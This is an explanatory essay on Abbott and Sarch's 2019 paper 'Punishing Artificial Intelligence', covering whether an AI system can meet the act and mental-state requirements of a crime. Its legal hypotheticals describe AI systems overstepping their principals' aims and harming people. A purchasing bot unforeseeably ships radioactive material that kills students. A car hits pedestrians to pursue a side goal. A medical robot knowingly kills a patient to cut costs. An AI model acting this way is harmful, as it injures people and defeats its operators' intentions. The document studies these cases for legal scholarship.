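# Alexander Sarch and Ryan Abbott on whether an AI system can meet the act and mental-state requirements of a crime

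## The 2019 paper, its question and the three positions

Criminal law applies to people and, in many countries, to companies. Since at least 2010, legal scholars have debated whether courts could also convict an AI system itself of an offence. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch, is one of the fullest treatments. It deals with cases where an AI system causes harm that would be criminal if a person had caused it, but no identifiable person is criminally at fault. Abbott and Sarch conclude that the law should not be extended to convict the system, although it could be, largely by methods that courts already use for companies.

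Abbott was then Professor of Law and Health Sciences at the University of Surrey and also held a post in medicine at the University of California, Los Angeles. Sarch was Reader in Legal Philosophy at Surrey, where he is now a professor. According to a University of Surrey profile, his book *Criminally Ignorant* defends the law's practice of treating people as if they knew something they did not, provided they are just as culpable as if they had known it.

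### The two parts of a crime

Most crimes require both an actus reus and a mens rea. The actus reus is the prohibited conduct and any result it must cause. The conduct has to include a voluntary act, or an omission where there was a duty to act. The mens rea is the state of mind that the offence requires.

American lawyers usually describe mens rea in the terms of the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute issued in 1962 for legislatures to draw on. There are four mental states in the provisions that appear in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* selection. Suppose that a roofer throws old tiles down into a street and one of them injures a passer-by. The actus reus is the same in each version of the story, and only the roofer's state of mind changes:

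- Purpose: the roofer's conscious object is to hit the passer-by.
- Knowledge: the roofer only wants to clear the roof, but a market fills the street and the roofer is aware that a tile is practically certain to hit someone.
- Recklessness: the roofer knows that people use the street and consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of hitting one of them.
- Negligence: the roofer never thinks of the people below, but should have been aware of that risk.

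The four terms are listed from most to least culpable. The drafters wanted them to replace older words such as "maliciously", which had no fixed meaning, according to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*. Recklessness and negligence both require a gross deviation from what a law-abiding or reasonable person would have done. If a statute names no mental state, the code requires at least recklessness, so negligence is enough only if the legislature has provided for it.

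The roofer might also close the street and post a lookout, yet still injure someone through a bounce that nobody could have expected. The roofer then has none of the four mental states, and the law treats the injury as an accident. Abbott and Sarch are interested in cases where the humans are this innocent but the machine's behaviour looks like more than an accident.

### Two automated shoppers

Abbott and Sarch begin with Random Darknet Shopper, a program that the art collective !Mediengruppe Bitnik ran between 2014 and 2016. The program had $100 in bitcoin to spend each week. It picked an item at random from darknet markets, bought it and had it sent to a gallery. In its first run, at Kunst Halle St. Gallen in Switzerland, it bought 12 items. Kunsthaus Zurich's *Refuse to be Human* (2021) records that the sixth was a pack of ten ecstasy pills. Abbott and Sarch also mention a Hungarian passport,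 although ZKM's *Random Darknet Shopper* page lists only a scan of one.

The public prosecutor seized the work the day after the exhibition closed. Three months later the artists got everything back except the pills, which the authorities had destroyed. The prosecutor dropped the case, reasoning that the public interest in the questions the work raised justified possessing and exhibiting the drugs. The decision cleared the artists and, according to Kunsthaus Zurich, the bot.

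This case is fairly easy because there were people to hold criminally responsible. One of the artists, Domagoj Smoljo, accepted responsibility for everything the bot did, saying that the artists had executed the code. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Splinter's *Robots are starting to break the law*, thought that leaving the bot running until it produced contraband was "hard to distinguish from intent". The Swiss authorities let the matter go because of the value of the art, so they never had to decide whether software can be guilty of a crime.

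Abbott and Sarch therefore change the facts to remove the human fault. In their hypothetical, a "Harvard Automated Shopper" buys class materials for incoming students. Its training data include online discussions of student engineering projects, from which it unforeseeably learns to buy radioactive material on the dark web and ship it to student housing, and students die. Both the programmers and Harvard, which bought and used the system, had lawful aims and took reasonable care.

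Could a prosecutor still reach a human being? Abbott and Sarch go through the doctrines that would normally do the work.

The innocent agency doctrine applies when a person commits a crime through someone who lacks criminal capacity. If an adult has a five-year-old deliver illegal drugs, the adult is liable and the child is not. By analogy, a person who programs a sophisticated system to break the law could be liable for what the system does. But the doctrine requires the person to intend the prohibited result, or at least to know that the agent will bring it about. Neither the programmers nor anyone at Harvard had any idea that the shopper would buy radioactive material.

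A defendant can be negligent without foreseeing a risk if they should have noticed it. Developers who should have seen that their system might kill someone could be charged with negligent homicide, and those who did see it and carried on could be charged with reckless homicide. Neither charge applies in the hypothetical, which assumes that a reasonable person would not have foreseen the purchase.

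That leaves constructive liability, under which a person who commits one crime can also be liable for a further result that they neither intended nor could have foreseen. In felony murder, the classic example, a burglar who enters a seemingly empty house and startles the owner is guilty of murder if the owner dies of a heart attack. Abbott and Sarch think constructive liability could cover hackers who use an AI system to drain a fund of currency and unexpectedly shut down an electrical grid. They suggest a new offence for such cases, "Causing Harm Through Criminal Uses of AI". But constructive liability requires a base crime, and there isn't one in the Harvard case.

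Whether the harm in this example was unforeseeable depends on how generally it is described. It is hard to predict that a shopping program would order radioactive material for a student, but much easier to predict that a purchasing system with access to the dark web might buy something dangerous. A prosecutor would presumably describe the risk in the second way. Abbott and Sarch address only the broadest version of this approach, a new crime of developing systems that foreseeably could create a risk of any serious harm. They reject it because every technology carries some risk of some harm, and most of the early developers of the internet would have been guilty. This seems right, but it does not settle how a court should treat a moderately general description. Foreseeability also changes over time, since after one such death the designers of the next shopping program could hardly call the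 danger unforeseeable. The hypothetical therefore shows that a gap in the law is possible, but the gap may be narrower, and may close faster, than the example suggests. Abbott and Sarch treat the gap's practical impact as an empirical question and do not try to answer it.

### Hard AI Crime

Sarch and Abbott use the term Hard AI Crime for cases that fall into the gap, where a machine functionally commits a crime and no identifiable person has acted with criminal culpability. The word "functionally" allows them to describe what the machine did without first deciding whether it has a mind.

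The contrast is with AI conduct that is reducible, meaning that it can be traced to the culpable conduct of particular people. Abbott and Sarch expect almost all AI crime to be of this kind. If someone throws a rock at a person, the thrower has committed battery and the rock has not, and the same goes for someone who builds a system to disable the safety features of a car. They give three grounds on which the law might treat AI conduct as irreducible instead:

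1. Enforcement: a culpable person exists but the police cannot identify them, as when the creator of a computer virus stays anonymous.
2. Practical: tracing the harm to individuals would be unworkable, because too many people contributed, because nobody can establish who contributed what, or because they acted far away or long ago. Open source software with thousands of contributors is the obvious example.
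3. Legal: the harm can be traced to individuals, but punishing them would be bad policy. Several people may each have been careless in a trivial way, with serious harm resulting only from the combination.

Sarch and Abbott largely set the enforcement ground aside, since unidentified offenders are a problem with or without AI. They also leave out a possible fourth ground, moral irreducibility, on which the law would treat the system as a genuine moral agent responsible for its own conduct. They consider it controversial and undertheorised, and doubt that it would survive a thorough search for bad human behaviour nearby.

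The Harvard case meets the definition of Hard AI Crime, which expressly covers cases where no person acted culpably, but it does not fit neatly under any of these grounds. Nobody in it was even trivially careless, so there is no misconduct that could be too scattered or too slight to pursue. The practical and legal grounds cover messier cases, which are probably more realistic because so many people contribute to a large system. When they wrote the paper, Abbott and Sarch knew of no high-profile example of either kind of case.

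### Who thinks a machine could be guilty

The best-known defender of punishing AI is the criminal law scholar Gabriel Hallevy. In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), Hallevy proposed three models of liability. Under the "perpetration-via-another" model, the system is an innocent agent and the human behind it is liable. Under the "natural-probable-consequence" model, programmers and users are liable when the harm was foreseeable. The machine itself is liable only under the "direct liability" model. Hallevy holds that once an AI entity satisfies every external and internal element of an offence, "there is no reason to prevent imposition of criminal liability upon it". Hallevy applies the same rule to humans, companies and AI, and sees no substantive legal difference between convicting a company and convicting an AI entity.

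Hallevy's claim is conditional, so a sceptic could accept it and still deny that a machine ever satisfies the internal element (mens rea). In *I, Robot- I, Criminal*, Hallevy draws the line where robots stop being tools, comparable to screwdrivers or telephones, and become thinking machines. The other side disputes whether "thinking" in this sense amounts to mens rea.

Ying Hu defends a narrower proposal in the 2019 article "Robot Criminals". As Abbott and Sarch report it, Hu would allow criminal liability for a robot that meets three conditions: it has algorithms capable of making nontrivial, morally relevant decisions, it can communicate those decisions to humans, and it is permitted to act on its environment without immediate human supervision. Hu compares these moral algorithms to a company's internal decision structure. What a company does in accordance with that structure counts as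 done for the company's own reasons, and therefore as intentional. Hu argues that the same holds for the robot. The proposal would not obviously cover the Harvard Automated Shopper, which acts unsupervised but, as described, has no algorithm for moral decisions. Hard AI Crime could come from similarly simple software, and Hu's proposal is limited to robots that resemble moral agents.

Sceptics think the idea of punishing AI is confused. They argue that a machine has no mind, so it cannot have a guilty mind, and that punishing it makes as much sense as hitting a computer when it crashes. Abbott and Sarch develop this into what they call the Eligibility Challenge, the objection that AI is the wrong kind of thing to punish, either because it has no mental states or because it cannot be culpable.

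Sarch and Abbott think the theoretical case for convicting an AI system is coherent, but that convicting one is not justified because less disruptive measures aimed at people would achieve much the same. Like Hallevy and Hu, they draw an analogy with companies, but unlike Hu, they do not claim that AI systems have genuine moral responsibility. They are concerned with legal culpability, which they consider less demanding than moral responsibility.

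### The test for punishment

The two halves of that position are consistent because Abbott and Sarch treat the possibility of guilt as only one part of the case for punishment. In their view, punishment is justified only if it would have sufficient benefits, respect certain negative limits, and be better than the feasible alternatives, including doing nothing.

On the benefits of punishing AI, the philosopher Peter Asaro has objected that punishment deters only agents who can recognise that their own choices resemble those of others who have been punished. Abbott and Sarch concede that existing AI systems would not respond to the threat of punishment. They reply that developers, owners and users would, since they would lose the income from a system if a court ordered it destroyed. A conviction might also give victims some vindication, though Abbott and Sarch worry that it could suggest that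 a machine is an actor on a par with a human.

The negative limits come from retributivism, the family of views that ties punishment to what an offender deserves. They include the desert constraint, which forbids punishing anyone beyond their culpability, and the requirement that a defendant be capable of culpability. The question of whether an AI system can satisfy the elements of a crime falls under these limits, and the following sections address it. Sarch and Abbott's case for punishing AI fails at the last part of the test, where punishment is compared with civil liability and regulation.

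### Assumptions and later versions

Abbott and Sarch define AI as a machine that can complete tasks that would normally require human cognition. They stress that such systems can act unpredictably, unexplainably and without direct human control. They also assume that all AI is narrow, so a program built to play Go could not translate English into French, and they cite expert opinion that general AI was at least a couple of decades away. By late 2026 a single general-purpose model can translate, write software, prove new theorems and work for long stretches as an agent, so the assumption no longer holds. Their argument does not depend on that assumption, and something like the Harvard case is easier to imagine with systems that have a wider range of action.

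Sarch and Abbott assume that AI systems have no experiences and no interests or well-being, and several of their replies to the retributivist rely on this assumption. They exclude "strong AI", meaning self-aware machines that could be morally culpable in the way humans are.

The article has appeared three times. The original, by Sarch and Abbott (2019), starts at page 323 of volume 53 of the law review. The free copy on PhilArchive has provisional page numbers from 101 to 162, and adding 222 gives the published page. Abbott (2020) reused the title for chapter 6 of *The Reasonable Robot*, a Cambridge University Press book, and Springer included *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) in the collection *Legal Aspects of Autonomous Systems*. The conclusion in all three abstracts is that punishing AI is not justified and that modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps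 with wider civil liability, would be better. The original abstract gives the capacity for culpability and the guilty mind as the principles that AI punishment seems to offend, but the summary of the 2020 chapter replaces the guilty mind with the requirement of a voluntary act.

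## Whether an AI system can perform a voluntary act

Abbott and Sarch consider a set of strict liability offences that only AI systems could commit. These offences would not require a guilty mind (mens rea), so they would avoid the objection that a machine does not have one. The prosecution would still have to prove a voluntary act, and it is unclear how software could perform one.

### Offences that need no mens rea

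A defendant can commit a strict liability offence without intending harm, knowing the relevant facts or even being careless. Most such offences are minor or regulatory. In Alabama, for example, a person who sells alcohol to a minor can be guilty without knowing the buyer's age. An equivalent offence for AI might require only that the system cause a death by supplying a dangerous substance. A court could then convict the Harvard Automated Shopper, the program that bought radioactive material for students, without proof of intent or knowledge. This would not breach the principle of legality, which requires proof of every element of an offence, because the offence would have no mental element.

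Strict liability has many critics. Abbott and Sarch quote Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, who thinks it punishes the innocent. Duff objects partly because defendants suffer burdens they had no fair opportunity to avoid, and partly because the law unjustly portrays them as wrongdoers or their conduct as wrong. Abbott and Sarch reply that the objection applies most strongly to people, and that the desert constraint does not obviously protect an AI system. They add that their answer would differ for a machine that could feel pleasure and pain, as many animals perhaps can.

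This reply addresses only part of Duff's worry, the unfairness to the defendant. If a conviction condemns conduct as wrong when nobody did wrong, the condemnation is just as false when the defendant is a machine. Abbott and Sarch come close to conceding this when they warn that strict liability for AI might dilute the public meaning of the criminal law. One of their reasons for punishing an AI system is to condemn what it did, and a conviction that requires no fault does so only weakly.

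### What makes an act voluntary

A strict liability offence requires no mens rea, but it still requires an actus reus. Wayne LaFave's treatise on American criminal law, which Abbott and Sarch cite, calls a voluntary act "an absolute requirement for criminal liability". The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Voluntariness*, a guide to that country's federal criminal code, similarly says that even where fault is irrelevant, the prosecution must prove a voluntary act, a voluntary omission or voluntary involvement in a state of affairs. If someone shoves a customer into a shelf of glasses, the customer has not committed even a strict liability offence of breaking them.

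Section 2.01 of the Model Penal Code, as excerpted by UMKC School of Law, requires conduct that includes either a voluntary act or the omission of an act that the person is physically capable of performing. It explains "voluntary" mainly by excluding reflexes, convulsions, movements during sleep or unconsciousness, and conduct under hypnosis. It also excludes any other bodily movement that does not come from the person's own conscious or habitual effort or determination. Abbott and Sarch quote a stricter reading by the legal philosopher Gideon Yaffe, under which "only bodily movements guided by conscious mental representations count".

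An AI system seems to fail this test in two ways. First, the code defines an act as a bodily movement, and a shopping program has no body. One could treat the program's electrical signals as its movements, but Pedro Freitas, Francisco Andrade and Paulo Novais reject that idea, according to Giannini's survey of the legal debate, *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. They compare it to saying that the relevant act in defamation is the movement of the speaker's tongue. Some theorists would accept that description of defamation, however. Child (2020), in *Defence of a basic voluntary act requirement in criminal law*, treats bodily movement as the most basic thing a defendant does, and the rest of the offence as built on it. The lack of a body may therefore be a problem with the code's wording more than a problem of principle.

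The lack of consciousness is harder to overcome. Abbott and Sarch assume that AI has no experiences, so on Yaffe's reading nothing an AI system does can be voluntary. Giannini quotes Abbott's later comparison with a hurricane, which "cannot perform an act but can cause no shortage of harm".

The code's wording is a little broader than Yaffe's because it includes habitual movement. Child gives the example of a driver who pays no attention to individual hand movements. The movements are still voluntary because they are part of driving, which the driver does intentionally. It is not obvious that "habitual" also covers a machine that, like the driver, carries out a task without attending consciously to each step, because the driver is a conscious person with a habit and the machine has never been conscious.

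### Changing the requirement by statute

Abbott and Sarch propose two ways around the problem. The more drastic is for a legislature to change or abolish the voluntary act requirement for new offences that only AI can commit.

The Model Penal Code provides some precedent for dropping the act requirement, though Abbott and Sarch do not discuss it in this connection. Section 2.05 lifts "the requirements of culpability prescribed by Sections 2.01 and 2.02" for violations, the code's category for petty infractions, and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly meant to impose absolute liability. Section 2.01 contains the act requirement, so their statement that this requirement applies to all crimes needs some qualification. The exception is of limited use, however, because the heading of section 2.05 refers to absolute liability reducing an offence to a violation, and a conviction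 for a petty infraction would be a strange response to the deaths of several students.

Abolishing the voluntary act requirement would also leave prosecutors with very little to prove. If prosecutors had to prove neither a guilty mind nor a voluntary act, a conviction would show only that the AI system caused harm, which a falling tree can also do.

### Liability for failing to avoid harm

Their less drastic proposal is to charge the system with an omission. Under the code, an omission can create liability if the statute defining the offence expressly allows it or if another law imposes a duty to act. According to the treatise section *Omissions* (2018), such duties can come from civil law, including contract and tort. Abbott and Sarch suggest that a legislature could impose absolute duties on AI systems to avoid certain kinds of harm. A system that breached one would be guilty of a strict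 liability offence by omission. Giannini reports that Ying Hu, who defends punishing some robots, would hold smart robots liable for failures to act even where they had no legal duty. Giannini objects that this departs from the principle of culpability.

Suppose a statute required every automated purchasing system to cancel orders for radioactive material bound for a residential address. To convict the Harvard Automated Shopper, a prosecutor would show that the duty applied to it, that it did not cancel the order and that students died as a result. The prosecutor would not have to show that placing the order was a voluntary act, because the charge would be for failing to cancel it.

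But the legislature would have had to foresee the danger to pass this statute, and in the hypothetical nobody could have foreseen it. A duty that covered the first case of its kind would have to be much more general, such as a duty to avoid causing death. It would then be hard to say which act the shopper omitted, because it could have cancelled the order, bought from another supplier, alerted a human or bought nothing.

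The code also requires the defendant to be physically capable of the omitted act. Whether the shopper is depends on what "capable" means. If the system only needs the technical means to cancel an order, it almost certainly passes. If it must also be able to recognise the material as dangerous, it may fail, because its training may not have taught it to. The word "physically" favours the easier test. A parent who does not know that a child is drowning in the next room is still physically capable of a rescue, and the parent's ignorance is a matter for mens rea. Child similarly reasons that if someone slips an illegal item into a person's bag and the person unknowingly carries it, the failure to get rid of it is voluntary and the missing element is knowledge.

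Physical capability would therefore be a problem mainly where the system could not prevent the harm, for instance if it could place orders but not cancel them. Even then, a prosecutor could argue that the system should not have placed the order. The code also defines an omission as a failure to act and an act as a bodily movement, so a legislature would need to define "act" to cover what software does.

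A more basic weakness of the omission route is that it relies on section 2.01 applying the word "voluntary" to acts but not to omissions. The commentary in the Hawaii State Legislature's *HRS §702-200*, however, requires "a voluntary act or voluntary omission", the Australian guide also refers to a voluntary omission, and Child argues that omissions must be voluntary too. On any of these views, the prosecution would again have to show that a machine can do something voluntarily.

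Nearly any act can also be described as a failure to refrain from it. If a legislature can treat buying as a failure not to buy, it could also impose a duty on sleepwalkers not to hit people and convict them by omission when they do. The rule that movements during sleep are not voluntary acts would then protect nobody. Abbott and Sarch might answer that treating acts as omissions is acceptable for machines because machines have no claim to be treated fairly. That may be so, but the justification would then rest on the lack of a claim to fairness, and the system would still not have performed anything like a voluntary act.

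### How much law would have to change

Abbott and Sarch give different impressions of how difficult it would be to address the voluntary act requirement through legislation. When they introduce the omission route, they write that a statutory amendment imposing the duties "is all it would take". Later, when they discuss the drawbacks of punishing AI, they write that a strict liability regime would need a legislative work-around for the requirement, which would mean "major revisions to the criminal law". The later passage does not mention the omission route.

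The later estimate seems more accurate, although a short amendment can make a major change. The Model Penal Code's definition of a person covers human beings and, where relevant, companies and unincorporated associations, so it would have to be extended to software. Abbott and Sarch say that an AI system would need legal personality before anyone could charge it. The code is only a model, so each state would also have to change its own law. The size of the reform matters to Abbott and Sarch's conclusion because one of their main reasons for not punishing AI is that doing so would disrupt the law more than the alternatives.

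Sarch and Abbott also treat the problem too narrowly. In answering the Eligibility Challenge, they raise the act requirement only for strict liability, but convicting an AI system of an intentional killing would also require a voluntary act. Attributing a developer's mental state to the system would not supply that act. When a company commits a crime, an employee usually has the mental state and carries out the conduct, but in the Harvard case the program placed the order itself.

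### Whether goal-directed behaviour is enough

Abbott and Sarch may already have the means to fill this gap. They suggest that an AI system could count as intending an outcome if it guides its behaviour to make that outcome more likely. They could use the same idea for voluntariness. The shopper was trying to obtain class materials, and it placed the order as a step towards that goal. On Child's approach, a movement is voluntary if it forms part of a wider intentional action, even when the defendant never intended the harm that followed. This fits strict liability, which requires a voluntary act but no intention to cause harm.

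It would also be inconsistent to accept a functional substitute for intention but not for voluntariness. The code defines purpose as having a "conscious object", so the ordinary legal definition of intention also includes consciousness. If an AI system can meet the intention requirement without being conscious, it is hard to see why it would have to be conscious to meet the act requirement.

Some sleepwalkers, however, can carry out long, organised sequences of behaviour, and the code still classes their movements as involuntary, so goal-directed behaviour is not sufficient for a voluntary act under the code. English law may be more favourable to the functional view. In *Coley* (2013), a man attacked a neighbour during what doctors called a brief psychotic episode. One doctor said the man believed he was a character in a computer game and was unaware of what he was doing. The court held that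 his behaviour was irrational but not wholly involuntary, partly because he remained capable of "complex organised behaviour". Child criticises the decision and points to *People v Newton*, an American case in which a court treated similarly complex movements as involuntary.

Another approach is to ask whether the defendant had a choice. The Attorney-General's Department considers conduct involuntary if the person lacked all capacity for choice. The legal scholar Dafni Lima, whose argument Giannini describes, denies that robots have this capacity. On this argument, a robot that changes route when it meets a table is following its algorithm, however complex, and cannot decide to keep hitting the table instead. This is convincing for a simple robot with a fixed rule. As a general argument, it would also rule out human choice on a deterministic view of the brain, because people could not have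 done otherwise either. Lima needs to identify a kind of choice that people have and algorithms lack.

### Whether acting requires an understanding of norms

According to Giannini, the German criminal law scholar Gerhard Seher holds that criminal law should concern itself only with actions that show at least a potential understanding of norms. To act in the legal sense, a person must be able to grasp what a rule means and take it into account when deciding what to do. This test does not depend on free will, because a human brain can meet it even if its decisions are fully determined. Seher wrote in 2016 that, as far as he knew, computers could not perceive norms as such without a human programmer to mediate. He allowed that self-driving cars might be different, since they can read and respond to traffic signs.

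Lasse Quarck, one of the few German scholars who favour criminal liability for AI, agrees that the systems of 2020 could not act if acting required an understanding of norms. But he thinks whether a system can act depends on how much normative content the concept of action includes. Some legal systems already convict companies for wrongs of the organisation as a whole, and Quarck proposes treating algorithmic wrongdoing the same way. Liability would then not require willed conduct by an individual.

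Seher's factual premise is out of date, because current language models can take a written rule, apply it to a new case and change their plans accordingly. Seher could reply that this is not real understanding, but he would then have to explain what more is needed, especially as he was willing to consider a car that reads traffic signs. His definition is also more demanding than the Model Penal Code's. A small child can reach out and take something voluntarily without understanding the law of theft, and American law deals with the child's immaturity separately, through the defence of infancy. Quarck avoids these difficulties, but if the wrong belongs to a whole system of people and software, it is less clear why the software should be the defendant.

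Sabine Gless and Thomas Weigend, also writing about German law, trace such disagreements to different theories of action. On one theory, any willed bodily movement is an act, and they think a robot's movements could qualify. A more demanding theory requires an act to express a purposeful will, and Gless and Weigend doubt that a machine pursuing its programmed goal understands the significance of what it is doing.

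### Disagreement about the requirement for humans

Theorists have not settled what the act requirement demands of people, either. Husak (2022), in *Rethinking the Act Requirement*, observes that American commentators accept it without reservation, while a handful of British writers, including Duff and Andrew Simester, are more sceptical. Duff argues that its defenders face a dilemma. If "act" has a reasonably definite meaning, many existing offences do not require one. If defenders stretch the word to cover omissions, possession and everything else the law punishes, the requirement no longer rules anything out.

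In *Is there an act requirement in the criminal law?*, Corrado starts from the idea that people should be punished only for something they do, not for being short or blond. But Corrado also worries, in a passage that Child quotes, that everyone would satisfy a rule that can be met by either moving or failing to move. Child accepts that the requirement is modest but defends it because it still rules out punishing people for their thoughts alone and excludes movements outside a person's deliberative control.

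This dispute affects how serious the obstacle is for AI. On Child's version, an AI system would need something equivalent to deliberative control over its output, and a lack of bodily movement would matter less. Husak has proposed replacing the act requirement with a control requirement, under which the defendant must have been able to prevent the state of affairs for which the law blames them. A court could examine this for the Harvard Automated Shopper by testing whether the program would have dropped the order if warned about the material.

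## How a guilty mind could be attributed to an AI system

The narrow Eligibility Challenge, as Abbott and Sarch call it, is the objection that a machine has no mental states and so cannot satisfy the mens rea element of most serious offences, including murder and fraud. Convicting it anyway would breach the principle of legality, because one element of the offence would be unproved.

Abbott and Sarch reply that a legal rule can supply the missing mental state. Companies do not literally have minds either, but courts convict them of offences that require intent, under rules that companies know in advance. This answers the worry about legality, provided that the rule for AI exists before the system acts, but it does not show that the rule is a good one. A statute that deemed shopkeepers to know the contents of every parcel in their shops would also satisfy legality, yet courts applying it would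 convict shopkeepers who did not know what the parcels contained. Any such rule therefore needs a reason for treating the defendant as having a mental state that it lacks.

### Respondeat superior

American courts attribute mental states to companies mainly through respondeat superior. If an employee acts within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, the employee's state of mind counts as the company's. For example, if a sales manager lies to customers to win contracts, courts treat the company as having the knowledge and intent that fraud requires.

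Abbott and Sarch suggest that the mental state of a developer, owner or user could pass to an AI system in the same way that an employee's passes to a company. If a developer built a trading program to deceive other investors, the program would count as intending to deceive them. They do not say exactly when this should happen, and the conditions would be hard to write. An employee acts for the company, which is a reason for the company to answer for the employee's state of mind, but here the program acts for the developer. It is also unclear what could replace the requirement of a benefit to the company, since Abbott and Sarch assume that AI systems have no interests.

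Even for companies, the rules for attributing a guilty mind vary widely. The Model Penal Code's version counts only the mental states of high corporate officials. The United Kingdom's approach was long unusually narrow, and even more restrictive than the Code's. But Sarch (2026) explains in *Corporate criminal law in the UK has massively changed this week* that within four years it became unusually broad, and that Parliament has now gone further than the United States. A 2023 act made companies liable for economic crimes committed by senior managers, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this to all crimes that senior managers commit within the scope of their authority. The manager need not intend to benefit the company, so a court can convict a company even when the company is the main victim.

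Abbott and Sarch describe such imputation rules as well understood and legally accepted. That is less true in continental Europe, where many lawyers strongly object to them. Italian criminal law ties punishment closely to personal culpability, and Italy classes companies' liability for their managers' crimes as administrative, although criminal courts impose the sanctions.

The British reform shows that a legislature can change the rules of attribution quickly and drastically. But even the new British rule requires a human being who has committed a crime. In a Hard AI Crime, where no identifiable person is criminally at fault, there may be no such person. The developers of the Harvard Automated Shopper had only lawful aims, so they had no guilty mind to attribute to it. Abbott and Sarch accept that respondeat superior is unlikely to be adequate in such cases. It works better when a developer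 intended harm, but then a prosecutor can charge the developer.

### The collective knowledge doctrine

A company may also have no single employee with the required knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals by a customer. The appeals court approved a jury instruction to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew.

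Abbott and Sarch cite the case as one version of the collective knowledge doctrine, but they have a narrower one in mind. If an organisation culpably interferes with its internal flow of information, for example when managers tell staff not to pass on safety complaints, the law treats it as knowing what it prevented itself from learning. For AI, the equivalent would be to treat the developers' recklessness or negligence in designing, testing or producing a system as the system's own. If the makers of a delivery robot skipped tests they knew were necessary and the robot injured someone, a court could treat the robot as reckless.

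The equal-culpability argument in Sarch's book *Criminally Ignorant* supports this kind of fiction. A courier who strongly suspects that a suitcase contains drugs, and avoids opening it so as not to find out, may be as culpable as one who knows. Sarch applies the same reasoning to companies, arguing that the law may pretend a company knew something if its conduct was as bad as acting with that knowledge.

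This defence does not transfer easily to AI. The courier's own misconduct makes up for the courier's missing knowledge, and a company's misconduct is that of its own members. Developers are not members of the system they build, so their recklessness shows only that they themselves are culpable. The defence also limits how much the law can impute. If the developers were entirely blameless, there would be nothing to impute. If several were each trivially careless, the law could not fairly treat their conduct as equivalent to recklessness about a death, because it would be less culpable.

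The Bank of New England version adds up knowledge without asking whether anyone was at fault, but it does not avoid this problem. In an example from Abbott and Sarch, two expert programmers separately write code for a self-driving car, and the two parts interact unforeseeably, so that the car deliberately hits people in striped shirts. Together the programmers know all the code, but neither has worked out what it will do, so adding up their knowledge does not produce knowledge of the danger.

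*Operational Agency* (2026) also draws on the collective knowledge doctrine, but uses the system's own goals as a proxy for mens rea. It compares these goals to a corporate policy and suggests that a goal such as maximising user engagement whatever the consequences might indicate recklessness or negligence. This approach does not depend on what any developer knew, and is closer to Abbott and Sarch's final proposal.

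### Defining mental states for machines

Finally, Abbott and Sarch propose defining intention, knowledge and recklessness directly for AI systems, by the role these states play in behaviour. They call this their most speculative answer. Courts might not have to examine a system's code. Jurors already infer a human defendant's intent from their actions, and an expert could explain in general terms how a given type of system produces its behaviour.

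Sarch and Abbott draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention. On this view, someone who intends an outcome guides their conduct towards causing it and is prepared to adjust that conduct in response to signs of success or failure. A court would therefore ask whether the AI system was looking for ways to make the outcome more likely, and whether it was disposed to change its behaviour accordingly.

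To attribute knowledge of a fact to an AI system, Abbott and Sarch would look for a sufficiently robust set of dispositions to answer yes if asked whether the fact is practically certain, to behave as if it is, and to revise plans on learning that it is not. Recklessness would require awareness of a lower but still substantial risk.

An example of a self-driving car, with invented probabilities, shows how the tests differ. In ordinary driving, the car has a 0.01% chance of hitting a certain pedestrian.

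- Purpose: the car steers towards the pedestrian, which raises the chance to 60%. The pedestrian steps aside, reducing it to 5%, and the car changes course to bring it back to 60%.
- Knowledge: the car takes a shortcut across the pavement where the pedestrian is standing, although its software estimates a 99% chance of a collision. If the pedestrian steps aside, the car does not follow.
- Recklessness: the software estimates a 5% chance of a collision, and the car keeps up its speed to arrive ten seconds earlier.

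The probability is lower in the first case than in the second, but purpose depends on what the car is trying to bring about. The third case shows that recklessness requires more than awareness of a risk. An automated ambulance might be justified in taking the same 5% risk to save a patient's life. A court would have to judge the reason for taking the risk as well as the system's estimate of it.

In a footnote, Abbott and Sarch consider a harder case, in which a car hits pedestrians because it aims to reduce the shadows on the street, which improves other measures of reliable driving. They suspect that the car hits them intentionally, since doing so is a means to its goal, just as killing a relative for an inheritance is a purposeful killing. Whether a collision is intentional seems to depend on how the car behaves. If the car follows a pedestrian who moves, so that the chance of a collision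 stays at 60%, the collision is a means. If it drives at a signpost to remove the signpost's shadow, with a 99% chance of hitting someone standing behind it, the collision is a foreseen side effect. Abbott and Sarch also allow that the law might have to abandon this distinction as unworkable.

Unlike the other two routes, this one does not depend on human fault:

| Route | What it needs | Does it work if no human is culpable? |
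|---|---|---|
| Respondeat superior | A person with the required mental state, and a rule passing it to the AI system | No |
| Collective knowledge rule | Reckless or negligent conduct by the developers | No |
| Direct analysis | Evidence that the system's behaviour or internal states meet a functional definition | Yes, if the system meets the definition |

The last condition matters in Abbott and Sarch's own example, the Harvard Automated Shopper. The shopper guided its behaviour towards buying class materials, but nothing in the example suggests that it adjusted its behaviour to make students' deaths more likely, or that it treated their deaths as practically certain or even as a substantial risk. A court could perhaps find that it intended to buy the material, but would probably have to acquit it of any homicide offence that required intention, knowledge or recklessness. So although direct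 analysis is the only one of the three routes that can apply when every human is blameless, a court using it may find the machine blameless too.

### Beliefs, goals and plans in software

Lagioia and Sartor (2019), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, give a more detailed account of a machine's possible mental states, dividing mens rea into cognition and volition. A system meets the cognition requirement if it can perceive its surroundings, combine what it perceives into a picture of the situation, and predict what will happen next. They argue that some AI systems can do all this, though by different methods from humans.

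Lagioia and Sartor also start from Bratman for volition, but they use belief-desire-intention systems, which engineers designed around such ideas. Such a system stores information about the world, goals and a library of plans. It counts as intending something when it has selected a plan to achieve it. Lagioia and Sartor describe a bot instructed to buy a music track at the lowest price it can find within 15 minutes. After searching, it forms the belief that a certain seller is cheapest and the intention to buy from that seller.

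Sarch and Abbott think that the difference between an intentional and an innocent harm can matter even when the defendant is a machine. If a medical robot gives a patient a drug without knowing about an allergy, the remedy may be to restrict the robot's tasks or improve its knowledge. If the robot knows that the drug will kill the patient and administers it to save the cost of treatment, the problem is the robot's choice of plan.

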